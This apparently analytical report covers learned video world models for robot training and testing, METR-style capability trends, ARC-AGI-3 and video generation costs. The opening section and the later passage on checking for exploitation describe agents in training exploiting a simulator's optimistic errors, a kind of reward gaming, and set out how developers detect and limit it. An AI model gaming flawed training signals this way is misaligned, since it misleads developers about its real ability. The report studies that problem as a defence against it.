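Optimistic errors do the most harm, because an agent in training seeks them out. *ProWorld* (2026) compares real and generated success for 12 combinations of policy and task. With success in percent, the line that best fits one version of its world model is

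$$y = 0.76x + 18.4$$

where $x$ is the real success rate and $y$ the predicted one. By this line, a policy that always fails in reality would appear to succeed about 18% of the time. When the researchers added recordings of failures to the training data, that figure fell to about 11%. Demonstrations mostly show a task going well, so a model trained on them alone sees few examples of a cup slipping.

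Dreamer 4's developers took several precautions against such errors. The world model learns to predict from a random sample of play, because learning from the parts where players succeeded would make it predict success too often. The part that generates frames doesn't receive the agent's task, so it can't produce a success just because the task calls for one. A penalty keeps the policy close to what people did in the recordings. That makes strange exploits less likely, but it also discourages good strategies that no player tried.

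The most direct check for exploitation is to compare the agent's success in imagined play and in reality as training continues. If success keeps rising in imagined play but stalls or falls in reality, the agent is learning to exploit the simulator's mistakes.

### Testing robots in generated video

Exploitation is less of a problem when developers use a simulator only for testing, since the policy never trains on the simulator's scores. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), a Google DeepMind report, describes one such simulator. The team trained Veo 2 further on robot recordings. Given views from four cameras and a list of planned robot poses, the resulting model generates what the cameras would see. The policy uses the generated frames to choose its next movements, and this continues for eight seconds. People then watch the video and judge whether the robot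 succeeded.

The team tested eight versions of a Gemini Robotics policy on five tasks for a two-armed robot, such as putting grapes into part of a box. They varied the scenes and reworded the instructions, sometimes adding spelling mistakes or using other languages. They also ran more than 1,600 trials on real robots across the whole project. The simulator ranked the eight versions accurately, but its predicted success rates were too low. A developer could use it to choose the best version, but not to decide whether that version was reliable enough for a customer.

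In harder tests, the researchers edited the starting picture to add a coloured cloth, a small toy, a large toy or an unfamiliar object that the robot had to handle. They then recreated these scenes with real objects. For the strongest policy, predicted and real success across the four kinds of change had a correlation of 0.86, where 1 means the points lie exactly on a rising line. With only four points, however, unrelated numbers would reach 0.86 or higher about one time in 14.

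The videos also showed why the policy failed, which is useful even if the success rates are wrong. Told to put a pink brush in a bowl, the robot reached for a more familiar banana. The researchers also used generated videos to look for dangerous behaviour. In one, the robot closed a laptop with scissors lying on it, and in another its gripper touched a person's hand as it reached for a red block. When the researchers rebuilt these scenes with props, the real robot behaved the same way. This method can find hazards before anyone gets hurt, but there may be hazards the simulator doesn't show.

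Eight seconds is short for a household task. The chores in the BEHAVIOR contest took people about six minutes on average, or 45 stretches of eight seconds. *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026) warns that small errors can accumulate when an agent keeps acting on generated frames. If each stretch had an independent 98% chance of staying accurate, the whole chore would stay accurate only about 40% of the time. The Veo simulator also had trouble with small objects, and in one video a new object appeared while the gripper was handling something else.

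Newer simulators run for longer. *ProWorld* tests tasks that often take more than half a minute and reports a correlation of 0.95 between predicted and real success, compared with 0.67 for Nvidia's Cosmos 3 Nano and 0.33 for Ctrl-World, an older robot world model, on the same test. These are the developers' own results, and the 12 data points mix different policies with different tasks. A simulator that predicts which tasks are hard could therefore get a high correlation even if it couldn't predict which of two policies would do better on the same task. To choose between policies, developers need the correlation within each task.

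### Do better-looking worlds help agents succeed?

*World-in-World* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tests whether video models help agents make decisions. The agent proposes several plans, and a video model generates a video of what each would lead to. The agent then chooses the plan with the best predicted result, acts on it and looks again. The agents act in hand-built simulators, so a program can check whether they succeed.

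In one task, the agent has to identify an object that is partly hidden or seen from an awkward angle. In another, it has to find the place in a house where someone took a photograph. The table compares a vision-language agent with one that follows simple rules, with and without help from a video model.

| Agent | Video model | Identifies the object | Finds the place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision-language model | None | 50.3% | 35.4% |
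| Vision-language model | Stable Video Diffusion, 1.5 billion parameters | 57.7% | 40.3% |
| Vision-language model | HunyuanVideo, 13 billion | 57.7% | 36.1% |
| Simple rules | None | 39.0% | 2.1% |
| Simple rules | Stable Video Diffusion, with extra training | 60.6% | 20.8% |
| Simple rules | Wan 2.1, 14 billion, with extra training | 63.0% | 22.9% |

Video models helped the agents. Runway's Gen-4, the best commercial one, raised the vision-language agent's score at identifying objects to 64.8% and cut the steps it needed from six to about four. But the larger generators had little or no advantage over the smaller one. Wan 2.1 is nine times larger than Stable Video Diffusion, yet after extra training on scenes paired with actions, it helped the rule-following agent find only three more places out of 144.

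Zhang and colleagues conclude that a model's response to controls matters more than its picture quality, and that extra training with actions helps more than switching to a better generator. This makes sense for navigation, since a beautiful picture of the view after a sharp left turn would mislead an agent trying to predict the view after a slight one. But nothing moves in the houses used for these two tasks, so the results provide little evidence about moving objects. The researchers also found improvements on four robot-arm tasks, where the model has to show how objects respond to the gripper.

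*WorldArena* (2026) reports a similar result for robot videos. Veo 3.1 and Wan 2.6 score highest for visual quality but gain little on the measures specific to robots, and models that make good-looking videos tend to drift away from the task. Models built for robots do better on structure and interaction.

Scores for robot videos can also mislead. *WorldArena* rates Ctrl-World highly for the accuracy of its movements, but its predictions of success had a correlation of only 0.33 in *ProWorld*'s test. Although the two tests use different tasks, the contrast suggests that a model can show a robot arm moving along the right path and still get the outcome wrong. The result of a grasp may depend on a few millimetres at the moment of contact, which is a tiny part of the video.

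### Video models as controllers

Ye, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies*, describe DreamZero, a world action model that Nvidia built from the 14-billion-parameter version of Wan 2.1. DreamZero receives an instruction, recent camera frames and the positions of the robot's joints. It then generates the next 1.6 seconds of video together with the movements that should produce it. In simplified form, the joint prediction splits into two parts:

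$$p(o, a \mid h, c) = p(o \mid h, c)\;p(a \mid o, h)$$

Here $h$ is what the robot has observed so far, $c$ is the instruction, $o$ is the future video and $a$ is the robot's movements. One network learns both factors. The factor $p(o \mid h, c)$ describes what should happen next, and the network can learn much of that from ordinary video. The factor $p(a \mid o, h)$ describes which movements would make it happen, and learning it requires recordings of robots.

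The training data for such models reflects this division. Nvidia's *Beyond VLAs* reports that the company trained Cosmos 3 on 348 million videos and 8 million action samples.

DreamZero avoids the drift that affects learned simulators. After the robot carries out a group of movements, real camera frames replace the generated ones in the model's memory, so mistakes in the generated video don't carry over into the next prediction. Speed was a bigger obstacle, because the first version took 5.7 seconds per prediction. Engineers reduced this to 0.15 seconds on two data-centre chips. The robot's visual memory is still only about six seconds long.

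Nvidia trained DreamZero on about 500 hours of robot recordings from 22 places, including homes, shops and offices, then tested it in new places with new objects. The test scores are Nvidia's own and give partial credit for unfinished tasks.

| Tasks | DreamZero | Best vision-language-action model |
|---|---|---|
| Ten tasks in the training data | 62.2% | 27.4% |
| Ten tasks absent from the training data | 39.5% | 16.3% |

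The unfamiliar tasks included ironing and untying shoelaces, so this is better evidence of breadth than a high score on familiar chores. But partial credit makes the robot look more capable than it is. On unfamiliar tasks with a different, one-armed robot, DreamZero averaged 49% progress but completed only nine of 40 trials (22.5%). The next-best model completed five, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

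Two other results suggest that better video would lead to better control. Most of DreamZero's failures began with a mistake in the generated video, which the robot then carried out. In a shorter training run, a version with 14 billion parameters made 50% progress on easy tasks, compared with 21% for a version with 5 billion. The smaller model more often generated things that weren't there and acted on them. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that this isn't enough evidence for a scaling law.

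DreamZero was also trained on 12 minutes of video of people doing nine tasks that were new to it, with no data on the people's movements. Its average progress on those tasks rose from 38.3% to 54.3%. This gain of 16 points is uncertain, with a standard error of about 13, and the tasks were no longer new to the model once it had seen people do them. If a larger test confirmed the result, it would ease the shortage of robot data.

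1X's *From Video to Action* makes the stronger claim that the policy controlling its NEO humanoid handles new objects and tasks without pretraining on large amounts of robot data, because it derives the robot's actions from generated video.

Praxis-1 takes the same general approach as DreamZero. According to Runway's *Praxis-1 is now available*, the company has published the model's weights under a licence that allows commercial use, so outsiders can check its claims. They can also compare it with other approaches on Nvidia's RoboLab leaderboard, which tests policies on 120 simulated handling tasks.

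| Policy | Type | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| AMP1 | Language-model agent | 86.0% |
| BiMind v0.5 | Vision-language-action model | 49.2% |
| Praxis-1 | World action model | 46.2% |
| π0.5 | Vision-language-action model | 28.0% |
| DreamZero | World action model | 25.7% |

DreamZero did no better than π0.5, which it had beaten in Nvidia's tests on real robots. Praxis-1 scored much higher than DreamZero but about the same as the best vision-language-action model, so starting from a video generator isn't a clear advantage on these tasks. A language-model agent scored far higher than both kinds of policy. Nvidia says the leaderboard's rankings closely match those from RoboArena, which uses real robots, but DreamZero's results show that individual comparisons can still differ.

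It's also hard to tell why Praxis-1 beat DreamZero, because Praxis-1 has 27.3 billion parameters, about twice as many as DreamZero, and the two models were trained differently. *OpenWAM* points out that existing world action models often differ simultaneously in their video generator, training and method of producing actions. It presents a common framework in which researchers can change one part at a time.

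### What hand-built simulators still do better

A developer who uses a hand-built simulator can change its physics deliberately. To train a walking robot, the developer runs thousands of copies of the simulator, each with slightly different friction, body weight, motor strength and delay. Training looks for the policy weights $\theta$ that do best on average:

$$\max_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim P}\left[J(\theta, \xi)\right]$$

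Here $\xi$ stands for one set of physical settings, $P$ is the range from which the program draws them, and $J$ is the policy's total reward under those settings. If the real floor's friction falls within the range, the real world is another variation to the robot. Varying the settings also makes the simulator harder to exploit, since a trick that depends on one exact setting will fail in most of the copies.

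Walking suits this method because a fairly small set of numbers describes the robot and the floor. Engineers can measure the robot's weight and motors in advance. The feet touch the ground in only a few places, and a robot that slips slightly can often recover on the next step.

Handling objects is harder, partly because of the fine details of contact that Goldberg describes. The simulator may also leave out something important. If it treats a cloth bag as a rigid box, no range of friction values will make the bag fold.

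Video models can show a bag folding without anyone writing equations for cloth. In its report on the Veo simulator, DeepMind gives the difficulty of modelling soft objects and liquids as one reason to use video models, and notes that making a hand-built simulator look like the real scene can take months. But unlike a hand-built simulator, a video model has no setting for friction. A developer can generate many different videos, but the outcomes they show may not include the real one, and PAWBench showed that the odds of an outcome in generated videos can be far from the true odds.

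Combining a physics engine with a video model, as *Matrix-Game 4.0* does, would narrow the visual gap, but the robot would still drop the bag if the engine modeled cloth incorrectly.

A claim that simulated data can replace real data therefore needs a test with real objects. Researchers should train one copy of a policy on simulated data alone and another on real data alone, then test both on a real robot with objects that neither dataset contained. They should report results for contact-heavy tasks, such as inserting a plug or folding a shirt, separately from results for picking things up, because simulation is weakest on contact-heavy tasks and good results on easy grasps could hide poor results there.

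### How to detect a self-reinforcing loop

Video models and agents could both improve for years because developers have more chips and data, even if neither helps the other. A self-reinforcing loop requires better video models to produce better agents, and those agents' experience to improve the video models in turn.

Researchers could test whether newer video models produce better agents by training the same agent in an older and a newer model, with equal computing power and the same real-world data, and comparing the results on unfamiliar tasks with real robots. To test whether better agents in turn improve video models, they could train two versions of the next video model, one with recordings of the improved agent's attempts and one without, and compare how well each predicts what happens on a real robot. They could repeat both tests with each new video model.

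Suppose the first improvement in the agent has size $g$, and each round of the loop produces a further improvement $k$ times as large as the last. If $k$ is less than 1, the total improvement approaches

$$g + kg + k^2g + \dots = \frac{g}{1-k}$$

With $k = 0.5$, the gains shrink each round, and their total approaches twice the original gain. If $k$ stays above 1, each gain is larger than the last, and progress accelerates until something else limits it.

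There is some evidence for each half of the loop, but not enough to estimate $k$. DreamZero did better with a larger video model, but it used the model for control, not practice. *WorldArena* measures how well policies work after training on generated data, but only on two tasks. For the other half of the loop, *ProWorld*'s recordings of failures raised the correlation between predicted and real success from 0.93 to 0.95.

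*World-in-World* found that extra training on actions and their consequences helped more than a better video generator. Agents produce this kind of data whenever they act, and robots that work all day could supply a great deal of it, including the failures that demonstrations leave out. This suggests a possible loop in which data from agents improves the video model, which might then train better agents. If the loop is real, a video model trained on the robots' attempts should produce better robots than one trained on the same number of hours of ordinary video, and the advantage should persist from one round to the next.

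## How fast and how broadly abilities are growing

Researchers can measure how quickly an ability has grown without knowing what caused the growth. The most widely quoted measurements come from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, and most of them are of software tasks. They are useful for judging progress in video generators and robots only if abilities outside software grow at a similar rate, or if all these abilities tend to improve together.

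### How METR measures a time horizon

METR gives AI agents more than a hundred tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, all with results that a program can check. It pays skilled professionals to attempt most of the same tasks and records how long they take. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, it then fits a curve to each agent's results:

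$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta\,\log_2(h/t)}}$$

Here $t$ is the time a person needs for a task, $p$ is the agent's chance of success, and $\beta$ sets how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon, $h$, is the value of $t$ at which $p$ is one half.

In METR's original study, $\beta$ averaged about 0.6, so doubling a task's length multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.8. The 80% horizon is then about 1/5 of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is about 1/200 of it. An agent with a 50% horizon of 16 hours would therefore reach 99% only on tasks of about five minutes. This last figure is an extrapolation, since METR doesn't report 99% horizons. Measuring them would take many more tasks, most of them very short. METR expects 99% horizons to grow at about the same rate as the others.

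A two-hour horizon means that an agent succeeds about half the time on tasks that take people two hours. Agents usually finish these tasks much faster than people do, and their success rate varies widely from task to task. GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

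### Growth outside software

In July 2025, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* extended the method to other kinds of work, using existing benchmarks with published scores. Many of these scores were a single percentage for the whole test, which isn't enough to fit both $h$ and $\beta$. In those cases METR assumed $\beta$ was 0.6 and found the horizon that would produce the published score.

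| Kind of task | 50% horizon in 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| Software, mathematics contests, science questions | 50 to 200 minutes or more | Doubles every 2 to 6 months |
| Using a computer through its screen | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar rate |
| Driving (Tesla's driver-assistance software) | Calculated from distance between driver takeovers | 0.6 doublings a year |
| Answering questions about a video | No meaningful horizon | Not applicable |

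Computer use was about two years behind software and reasoning. This is consistent with the fiftyfold gap, which is 5.6 doublings, or 22 to 23 months at four months each. Part of the gap may have come from clumsy control rather than poor planning. In OSWorld, one of the two computer-use tests, more than 75% of the failures examined involved inaccurate mouse clicks.

METR based the driving figure on different data, the average distance that Tesla drivers reported between takeovers. It converted that distance to minutes and multiplied by 0.69, the same factor that links error rates to task length when errors occur at a constant rate. Drivers may switch the system on only where they trust it, which would make the estimated horizon too long. METR also thinks Waymo is probably far ahead of Tesla, so the line shows Tesla's progress, not the limits of self-driving.

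The method did not work for video understanding. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% of questions correctly on videos shorter than two minutes and 67.4% on videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extending that trend would put the 50% mark beyond 1,000 minutes, which is not a sensible description of what the model could do. A question about an hour of film may need no more steps than a question about a minute of it, so video length doesn't measure difficulty. These tests also cover watching video rather than making it, and it isn't obvious how much human working time to assign to a generated clip.

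Robots are nearly absent from the comparison. METR's appendix lists RLBench, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks, with human times based on the lengths of demonstrations. But the discussion of results includes no horizon or growth rate for it.

The one-year rise from 11.2% to 38.1% of chores completed in the BEHAVIOR contest allows a rough estimate for simulated robots. If every chore took a person six minutes, about the average, and $\beta$ were 0.6, the horizon would have risen from about 33 seconds to 3.4 minutes, doubling every four and a half months. That is as fast as software. But if failures strike at a constant rate, the growth is

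$$\frac{\ln 0.112}{\ln 0.381} \approx 2.3$$

which is one doubling every ten months. Nobody can choose between these two figures without success rates for chores of different lengths. Both also describe chores that the robots had trained on, so neither measures how quickly robots are getting better at housework in general.

### Software horizons in 2026

With a larger set of tasks, METR (2026) found that the software horizon had doubled every 196.5 days over the whole series of models and every 130.8 days, or 4.3 months, since 2023. It also noted that the newest models failed few of the tasks. This makes their horizons hard to measure, because fitting the curve requires failures as well as successes. In May 2026, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with that set.

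*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's next update, came out on 20 November. It added tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer, and tasks that are more open-ended. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that would take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles every 3.6 months. A working week is about two and a half times the old 16-hour limit, so this result depends heavily on the estimated lengths of the new tasks.

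WeirdML, a separate test in which language models write machine-learning programs for unusual data, gives a similar rate. *WeirdML Time Horizons* reports that the time horizon grew from 24 minutes for GPT-4 in June 2023 to about 38 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, doubling every 4.8 months (95% interval: 3.8 to 5.8).

However, equal multiples of the time horizon may not be equal gains in ability. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans. Difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. A model family that improved at a constant pace would seem to improve quickly over that range and then slow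 down. If robot tasks have a similar flat range, a year of fast growth in the robots' horizon could overstate their gain in ability.

Real work is harder than the tests. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates how often coding agents complete the company's own research tasks without help. From March to October 2026, success rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. By METR's formula, with the usual slope, each gain equals about two doublings of the time horizon in seven months. That growth is close to METR's rate, but the level is far lower. An agent that completes fewer than half of its two-to-four-hour tasks has a horizon of perhaps two or three hours, not a working week.

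Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, also argues that the gap between tests and real work is widening. He finds that the 80% horizon at OpenAI grew much more slowly between June and October than forecasts based on METR's chart implied. But four months is a short period, and staff may have given agents a different mix of tasks as the agents improved. His evidence that the gap is widening is therefore much weaker than his evidence that it exists.

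### Three more years of the same trend

A horizon that doubles every four months becomes 512 times longer in three years, after nine doublings. At Tesla's rate of 0.6 doublings a year, it would grow by a factor of $2^{1.8}$, or about 3.5, in the same period.

| Trend | Doubling time | Growth over three years |
|---|---|---|
| Software and reasoning, fastest | 2 months | 262,144 times |
| METR's November update, as reported | 3.6 months | 1,024 times |
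| Round figure | 4 months | 512 times |
| WeirdML | 4.8 months | 181 times |
| Software and reasoning, slowest | 6 months | 64 times |
| METR's whole series | 196.5 days | 48 times |
| Tesla | 20 months | 3.5 times |

Starting from 16 hours, 512-fold growth leads to about 8,200 hours, or roughly four years of full-time work. Starting from two minutes, about the level of computer use in early 2025, it leads to 17 hours. A household robot might improve 512-fold at planning but only 3.5-fold at handling objects, and its handling would then limit what it could do. METR similarly argues that the date when research or the economy is automated depends on the last skills to improve.

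Each of these lines summarises what some set of causes did over a few years, and extending it assumes that those causes, or equally strong replacements, will keep operating. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post on the January figures, identifies the growth of reinforcement learning as one such cause. Horizons grew about threefold a year before 2024 and about tenfold a year afterwards, and the post expects slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of computing power. A developer who spends 1% of a training budget on reinforcement learning can increase that amount tenfold and raise total spending by only 9%. If reinforcement learning already uses half the budget, the same tenfold increase makes the whole budget five and a half times larger. The reported 3.6-month doubling in November shows no sign of the slowdown so far.

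AI's help with AI research may be a growing cause of progress. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much Anthropic's models are speeding up its research. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and attributed about 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports critics' complaint that METR depends on the company's cooperation. The measure covers well-specified tasks that are easy to check, so it may overstate the real gain. Faster programming should also help people who train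 simulated robots, but it helps much less with work that requires a robot hand to handle thousands of real objects.

Extrapolating Tesla's slow trend could underestimate future progress, because slow trends are no more certain to continue than fast ones. A new training method or better sensors could make driving software and robot hands improve much faster than they did before 2025.

### One general ability or several

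If a system that improves at mathematics also tends to improve at coding, science and computer use, a forecaster can learn about one from the others. The research group Epoch AI builds this idea into its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one number per model. In essence, it fits

$$s_{mb} \approx \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)}}$$

where $s_{mb}$ is the score of model $m$ on benchmark $b$, $C_m$ is the model's general capability, $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty, and $\alpha_b$ sets how sharply the benchmark separates weak models from strong ones. No model has to take every test. If an old model and a newer one share one benchmark, and the newer one shares a harder benchmark with the newest, the index can place all three on one scale. This matters because models outgrow benchmarks within a year or two.

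Epoch AI scores GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150 and GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) at 167, a gain of about 16 points a year, compared with a trend of 14 since September 2024. Progress in the best public models has therefore sped up far less than the doubling of pace that METR inferred at Anthropic, although METR looked at a single company and counted models that Anthropic had not yet released.

The formula gives each model a single capability score, so the index assumes that abilities improve together and can't show that they do. Two findings support the assumption. One number per model reproduces scores on many tests fairly well, and METR found exponential or faster growth in every domain where it could fit a trend. The METR finding is weaker evidence than it sounds, because any two scores that rise every year will correlate, even if neither kind of progress helps the other. A stricter test is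 whether, among models released at about the same time, the ones that are better at mathematics are also better at everything else.

Even within AI research, success varies widely by type of work. OpenAI's agents completed 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching them, and 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. Models' judgment also lags. METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Still, the best models have moved from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" on that work within a year, so their judgment seems to be improving from a low level.

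It is less clear whether embodied tests belong to the cluster. In 2025 there was good reason to think they didn't, since untrained Gemini models could barely act in games. By late 2026, GPT-6 Astra roughly matched the specialists in BEHAVIOR, but only when conventional software handled the movement. The ability to decide what to do may therefore be joining the cluster while the ability to move the gripper stays outside it.

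A small experiment could show whether general models' success with robots follows their position on Epoch's index. Researchers could give ten models of different ages the same robot controller and compare the results. One strong result from the newest model can't show this, because nobody knows how earlier models would have done with the same tools.

Video generators can't be placed on the index in the usual way because they don't answer science questions or write code. Within video, scores tend to rise together on tests that grade one clip at a time, and the gain from Veo 2 to Veo 3 on mazes is consistent with this. On PAWBench, however, newer generators came no closer to the true odds of physical events. We would expect this pattern if video tests shared a common factor consisting largely of what viewers and graders can see in one clip.

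### ARC-AGI-3

The best recent evidence about unfamiliar tasks comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of two-dimensional puzzle games. The games come without instructions, but people can solve all of them. ARC Prize, the nonprofit that runs the test, describes it in its *Leaderboard* as a challenge to adapt on the fly to new interactive environments. A player has to work out what the controls do, what counts as winning and how to win. The test measures whether the player succeeds and how efficiently it learns.

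When ARC-AGI-3 was released in March 2026, the best model scored 0.5%. On 3 September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported a score of 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra, in a run that cost $26,000. This score, which is comparable with the March one, comes from ARC Prize's Standard harness (the software that connects a model to the games), which lets the model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. Astra scored 99.9% with a different harness that uses OpenAI's own methods of managing the model's memory.

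OpenAI had already shown in July how much the harness matters. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes giving an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, two features that kept its earlier reasoning available and compressed its history when it grew too long. In one game, no frontier model had got past the first level with the official harness, but GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels with the two features. The model hadn't changed, so its earlier low score was partly due to forgetting.

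The gap between 62.7% and 99.9% is therefore a difference between two set-ups on the same day, not a gain over time. The neutral harness is fairer for comparing models, but the higher figure is reasonable for judging what a finished product could do in such a game, because a customer would use the product with its memory features on. According to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, Astra beat the human standard for efficient play on 96% of levels and needed 51.7% fewer actions per level than people on average.

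Even the lower score contradicts the expectation that agents would stay near zero on each new test. In six months, agents went from scoring almost nothing to scoring well over half on games designed to resist memorization. But ARC Prize itself warns that saturating the test doesn't prove general intelligence, because its worlds are closed and deterministic, meaning that the same action in the same situation always has the same result. The worlds are also simple grids where nothing slips, and a wrong move lowers efficiency but doesn't break anything. ARC-AGI-3 is good evidence that agents now learn unfamiliar rules quickly, but it hardly tests whether they can handle physical objects, such as a wet plate in a gripper.

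### Which tests get built

Few researchers want to spend months building a benchmark that every system will fail for ten years, or one that every system already passes. METR suspects that this preference biases its comparison towards domains where progress was likely soon after publication. VGI-Bench openly used much the same criterion to choose its video tasks.

Cost adds to the bias, because designers prefer tasks that are cheap to run and that a program can score. Those are the tasks on which developers can train a model by reinforcement learning. As Naam argues, automatic scoring favours clear-cut work over messy work. Performance dropped substantially when METR had people judge agents' output as a whole instead of relying on automatic checks alone.

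The choice of measure also limits which abilities the evidence covers. METR leaves out a domain if the time humans need for a task barely predicts whether models succeed. This is sensible, because a time horizon would be meaningless there, but it removes some abilities, including video understanding, from the chart. METR also had very few domains with short horizons, so it couldn't tell whether such domains usually catch up or stagnate.

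If half of all skills doubled every four months and the other half every twenty months, and people built tests mostly for the first half, nearly every published chart would show 512-fold growth over three years. The charts would be correct, but it would be wrong to generalize from them to AI abilities as a whole.

Some tests, such as ARC Prize's, are deliberately built from tasks that are easy for people but hard for AI systems, so scores start low. This guards against the charge of choosing an easy target, but a famous unsolved test attracts money and effort that a dull household task doesn't.

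### Measuring the rate for robots

METR includes task-by-task results for RLBench in the first entry of its list of possible experiments, because they would show whether longer robot tasks are harder. If they aren't, a time horizon is the wrong measure for robots too, and researchers should report plain success rates. BEHAVIOR's organizers could help answer the same question by publishing every attempt at every chore, along with how long a person took to do the chore by steering the robot.

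Measuring the trend reliably would require tasks that range from a few seconds to several hours, because a horizon that doubles every four months grows 64-fold in two years and would soon exceed the longest tasks in a narrow set. Some of the tasks should come without demonstrations. The organizers would also have to rerun older systems whenever they changed the rules, since a new time limit can change scores in ways that look like progress or hide it.

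Real robots need a record like the one Tesla drivers keep, showing the working time between human interventions, but for a fixed mix of jobs. Otherwise a company could raise the average time by moving its robots to easier work. The record should also separate failures of judgment from dropped or jammed objects, because judgment and handling may improve at very different speeds.

Such data could establish the rate of improvement fairly quickly. By METR's formula with the usual slope, a robot that succeeds on half of its tasks of a certain length would succeed on about 86% of them a year later if its horizon doubled every four months, and on about 59% if it improved at Tesla's rate. A few hundred trials would be enough to distinguish the two rates.

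## What could slow the trend, and how earlier forecasts did

Three more years of growth at recent rates would require companies to keep paying for chips, footage and researchers. Video generation has become much cheaper, which should help. But OpenAI closed the best-known video generator in 2026 while still adding features to it, so falling prices don't guarantee that developers will keep working on video generation.

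### What generated video costs

Since 5 November 2026, Google has charged developers $0.07 per second for 720p video from Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash. The Decoder's *Google's Veo 3 video generation model launches on Gemini API* and *Google adds image-to-video and Veo 3 Fast to the Gemini API* (2025) give the company's prices from the previous year.

| Date | Model | Price per second at 720p |
|---|---|---|
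| July 2025 | Veo 3 | $0.75 |
| July 2025 | Veo 3 Fast | $0.40 |
| August 2026 | Gemini Omni Flash, preview | About $0.10 |
| November 2026 | Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash | $0.07 |

Veo 3 Fast is the fairest comparison for the new model, since Google sells both as its quick, cheap option. The price fell by 83% in 15 months, halving about every six months. Outsiders can't tell how much of the drop came from cheaper computation and how much from Google accepting a smaller margin.

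Generating a 90-minute film (5,400 seconds) once costs $378. The film would consist of 360 separate 15-second clips, and many would need retakes. A film-maker who keeps one take in ten would pay $3,780 and have 15 hours of footage to watch. Infobae's *Qué ofrece Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash para la creación de clips* (2026) describes how users can reduce that cost by drafting at low resolution, correcting single details, and enlarging only the clips they approve. Retakes help less when the model usually gets a scene wrong, and Mediasat reports that Google admits Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash still has difficulty with fast sports and complex physics.

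The $378 also depends on making the film in 15-second pieces. A single 90-minute pass would be 360 times as long. If the whole cost grew with the square of the length, as the cost of attention does, the film would cost about $136,000. Long scenes could therefore remain expensive even when clips are cheap, unless developers find a way for the model to keep track of the story without comparing every moment with every other.

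At Google's price for Gemini Omni, 10,000 hours (36 million seconds) of generated experience for an agent would cost $2.52 million. This is only a rough guide, because Gemini Omni produces finished clips that an agent can't act inside. A developer who runs a learned simulator on rented chips could pay far less. Dreamer 4's world model runs Minecraft in real time on one chip. The table below uses illustrative values for the chip rental price, $3 an hour, and the number of simulated worlds per chip.

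| Source of experience | Worlds running on one chip | Cost per hour of experience | Cost of 10,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's clip price | Not applicable | $252 | $2.52 million |
| Learned simulator | 1 | $3 | $30,000 |
| Hand-built simulator with camera images | 10 | $0.30 | $3,000 |
| Hand-built simulator without images | 1,000 | $0.003 | $30 |

The $3 figure is optimistic for a general world, since Dreamer 4's model is small and covers only one game. Even a cheap learned simulator costs more to run than a hand-built one, but it saves people from having to build each world.

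If engineers spend $500,000 on a simulated kitchen with working drawers and taps, it becomes cheaper overall than video at Google's clip price after about 2,000 hours of practice, and cheaper than the $3 simulator after about 185,000 hours. Hand-built worlds therefore suit an agent that needs a great deal of practice in one place. Broad ability probably requires a little practice in each of thousands of places, which suits learned simulators, so it would benefit most from cheaper generated video.

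### Why OpenAI closed Sora

When OpenAI launched Sora 2 in September 2025, it argued in *Sora 2 is here* (2025) that video models with better world simulation would be critical for training AI that understands the physical world. The Sora app soon topped Apple's US app chart, but on 24 March 2026 OpenAI announced that it was closing the app. OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation* gives the closing dates as 26 April for the app and website and 24 September for the API, which let other companies' software use the model.

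The model was still improving. According to TechInformed (2026), OpenAI gave API customers longer clips and 1080p video on 12 March and added an editor to the app on 19 March, five days before the announcement.

Demand for Sora was weaker. Engadget's *OpenAI is shutting down its Sora video generation app* (2026) cites estimates from the analytics firm Appfigures that new downloads fell 32% from November to December 2025, a time of year when most apps do well. PetaPixel's *OpenAI Kills Sora and Loses Disney’s $1B Investment* (2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that some employees were surprised by how many resources Sora received, given the apparent lack of demand.

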